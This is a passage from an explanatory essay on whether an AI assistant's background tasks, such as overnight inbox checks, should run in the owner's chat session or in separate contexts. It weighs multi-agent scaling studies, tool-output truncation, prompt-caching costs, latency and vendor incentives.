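Anthropic's comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from extra tokens. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove that difference by giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total number of steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In the simplest team, the agents worked alone and software joined their answers. The others had a coordinator, discussion between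 the agents, or both.

The last two columns show how far the average scores of the worst and best kinds of team differed from the single agent's, in relative terms:

| Task | Single agent's score | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
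| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the difference between teams and single agents was −0.3%. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read regulatory news, another can read the company's filings and a third can assess its operations before a coordinator combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the material into place and crafts the object. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another handled an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. Messages between them used up much of the budget for this three-step task.

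Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of a set of tasks. Their results fit this only loosely. Some teams of agents did slightly better than the single agent on the office work, where it scored 63%, and most gained little or nothing on the command-line tasks, where it scored 34%. The estimate comes from a statistical model that explains about 37% of the variation in scores on configurations it wasn't fitted to. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, had reported 51% for an earlier version that used four of the six benchmarks. The model is better at ranking designs, and picked the best of the five in 87% of new cases.

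Kim and Liu also describe the choice of design as a safety feature, because mistakes grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams without communication and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These factors are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The teams' task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

All the models date from 2025, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration. If the 45% threshold is roughly right, today's stronger models should gain less from working together, because they can do more of these tasks alone.

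The study also divides one task among several agents, whereas the nine o'clock inbox check and the chat are mostly separate tasks. Neither depends much on the other, so they are more like the parts of a financial analysis than the steps of a Minecraft recipe. But if the owner asks the assistant to read a bug report, change the deployment plan and then deploy, each step depends on the one before. The results support keeping those steps in one context, but they don't support adding every morning's email to it.

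### Losing text in an almost empty window

A shared session does not guarantee that the model receives everything the assistant has read. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) show this in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, a study of their own agent, which looks for the causes of faults in recordings of Linux system activity. Over 720 runs, the harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, before the model received them, even though the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the model's context window.

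The harness cut any long result at a fixed number of characters, which removed the end and broke the data's format. In the truncated results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another, further down, in 4.7%. If a mail tool listed messages in order of arrival and the harness cut the list in the same way, the long newsletter could fill the character limit. The two emails after it would then be missing even from a shared session.

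The agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of every 60 faults when the evidence was in the part that usually survived truncation, and 0 to 24 of every 60 when it was in the part that was usually cut. To test whether truncation caused this difference, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness and then deliberately reintroduced the truncation. Even when truncation removed the program responsible from every listing, the agent named it in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without truncation. But it typically needed 76 tool calls instead of 53, and twice as many computations.

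The agent could make up for the loss because the program at fault was the busiest on the machine and appeared at the top of other tables. With a less conspicuous program, in a recording from a real deployment, the agent succeeded in three of six runs with complete results and none of five with truncated ones. These runs are too few to settle whether truncation explains the original difference. All the experiments used a single harness, but Sehgal and colleagues found that two of seven popular agent frameworks also cut tool output by position.

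The loss happens before the text enters any window, so merging two contexts wouldn't prevent it, but separating them adds one more place where information can be lost. In another set of runs with the same harness, 98 of 554 workers passed nothing to the part of the system that wrote the verdict, which treated the missing results as if those workers had found nothing. An inbox assistant has the same problem if a missing report could mean either that nothing urgent came in or that the check failed. Requiring every check to return a result, even "nothing found", would let the harness distinguish the two cases.

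### What a half-hourly check costs

Prompt caching makes a long shared session much cheaper than its length suggests. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write text into a five-minute cache and twice the normal price for a one-hour cache. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most models, 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price for a cache that lasts at least 30 minutes and 2.5 times for one that lasts at least 12 hours. For GPT-5.6 on Amazon's cloud service, reads cost 0.1 times the normal price, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing explicit prompt caching for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of Amazon's text.

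The table compares ways to run one background task on Anthropic's models. It gives the cost of the starting context in token-equivalents, where one equals the price of one ordinary input token on the same model:

| Starting context | Reads at 0.1 | Reads at 0.05 | Reads at 0.025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000-token chat, cache still live | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 100,000-token chat, cache lapsed and written again | 125,000 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
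| Fresh context of 5,000 tokens | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 60,000 tokens of chat, cache still live | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| The same 60,000 tokens loaded into a separate context | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

If *L* is the length of the chat, *N* the length of the fresh context and *r* the price of a read, the fresh context is cheaper than a live chat when

*N* < *r* · *L*.

For a 100,000-token chat, the limit is 10,000 tokens at the usual read price and 2,500 at Fable 5.1's lower price. Cheaper reads therefore make sharing more attractive, as long as the cache is live.

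A five-minute cache has usually expired by the time a half-hourly check runs. The assistant runs 16 checks between midnight and eight in the morning, while the owner sleeps. Running them in her chat would cost 16 × 125,000 = 2,000,000 token-equivalents. A one-hour cache would reduce the total to 350,000 (200,000 for the first write and 15 × 10,000 for the reads), provided that each read renews the hour. Running each check in a fresh context would cost 80,000 in total. OpenClaw's developers gave this kind of saving as their reason for offering isolated heartbeats.

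These figures exclude the emails and the model's replies, and include only one call per check. A check needs at least two, one to request the mail and one to write the report, and the second call has to read the chat again. In a shared session, the emails also stay in the history. At the usual read price, 40,000 tokens of email add 4,000 token-equivalents to every later call, even when the owner asks about something unrelated.

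Harnesses can reduce some of these costs by skipping the cache write when the text is unlikely to be reused soon. OpenAI documents a mode for this, in which uncached text costs the normal price, so reloading a 100,000-token chat would cost the same as 100,000 normal-price tokens instead of 125,000. A fresh context can also use caching, because its instructions are the same every time. If its 5,000 tokens meet the vendor's minimum length, reading them from a live cache at the usual price would cost the same as 500 normal-price tokens. When both contexts have a live cache, the shorter one is always cheaper.

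Sharing a context saves money when the task needs the chat. If the owner says "Draft replies based on everything we discussed today" and that discussion runs to 60,000 tokens, processing it costs ten times as much in a separate context as in a live session. Forking the conversation avoids the extra cost by reusing the cached part.

This saving can conflict with security. According to Anthropic, a request begins with the tool descriptions, then the system prompt, then the messages. If the harness removed the tool for sending mail from the fork's list, nothing after it would match the cache, and the provider would charge full price for all 60,000 tokens. The harness can avoid this by leaving the description in place and refusing any call to the tool.

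Cost is therefore a reason to share a live conversation with a task that depends on it, but it doesn't explain why an overnight inbox check would run in the chat by default.

### How long the owner waits

Caching also saves time. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports a test with 2,300 prompts in which cached requests were 7% faster when the prompt had 1,024 tokens. When the prompt had more than 150,000 tokens, the model began its reply 67% sooner. If the harness removed the morning's emails from the owner's chat just before her question at eleven, she would wait longer for the reply.

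Pan and colleagues reduce this delay by preparing the shorter context in advance. This works because the harness can often shorten each part of a history without knowing what comes later. For example, it can replace an email with a reference to a stored file as soon as the email arrives. The server processes the shortened version while the conversation continues with the original text, then switches to the shortened version when the history reaches its limit. This method cut the wait for the first token after the switch by a factor of up to 11.9.

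The background work still uses computing power. It also requires changes to the software that runs the model, which a company renting a model through an interface can't make. An isolated inbox check needs neither the background work nor the software changes, and although it may start more slowly, nobody is waiting for it at nine o'clock.

### One list of messages

Developers train their models on a single list of messages with roles. Adding separate channels for data, such as trained markers or rotated embeddings, requires new training, so a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model can't do it by itself.

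Even a small extension of the format takes time to spread. An early version of Anthropic's guide to mid-conversation system messages covers only Claude Opus 4.8 and lists the feature as unavailable on the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic has since extended the feature to newer models, and AWS now documents it. A harness such as OpenClaw, which lets users choose their model, has to send messages in a form that all those models accept. This may be one reason it sends heartbeat prompts as user messages.

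The compatibility argument explains why products rarely have a separate data channel within one context, but not why they put automation and conversation in the same context. A harness can run the inbox check as a second, ordinary list of messages on the same model. CaMeL also works with unmodified models, though it fails at some tasks that an ordinary agent completes.

But models haven't fully learned to hand work from one context to another. Yan reports that agents at Cognition wrongly assumed that the subagents they started shared their information. Subagents also didn't pass back discoveries for other agents to use unless Cognition's engineers arranged for it. Yan blames the training, which hadn't required models to do this. Cognition has improved these handovers with extra engineering, and Yan expects newer models to need less of it.

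### Keeping the customer

Memory also gives vendors a possible commercial motive. An owner whose assistant has collected months of her plans, contacts and preferences would have to export them or give them up to switch to a competitor. A vendor might therefore want every feature, including background work, to add to one shared memory.

This explanation is an inference about motives, and the evidence from products is mixed. OpenAI's dots use the same memory in the app and in text messages, which fits the explanation. But OpenAI also launched ChatGPT agent without memory, for security reasons, and lets users confine memory to a single project.

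The motive would explain shared memory at most, but not shared sessions, because a vendor could run each inbox check in its own context, save a few notes from it, and make the assistant just as hard to leave.
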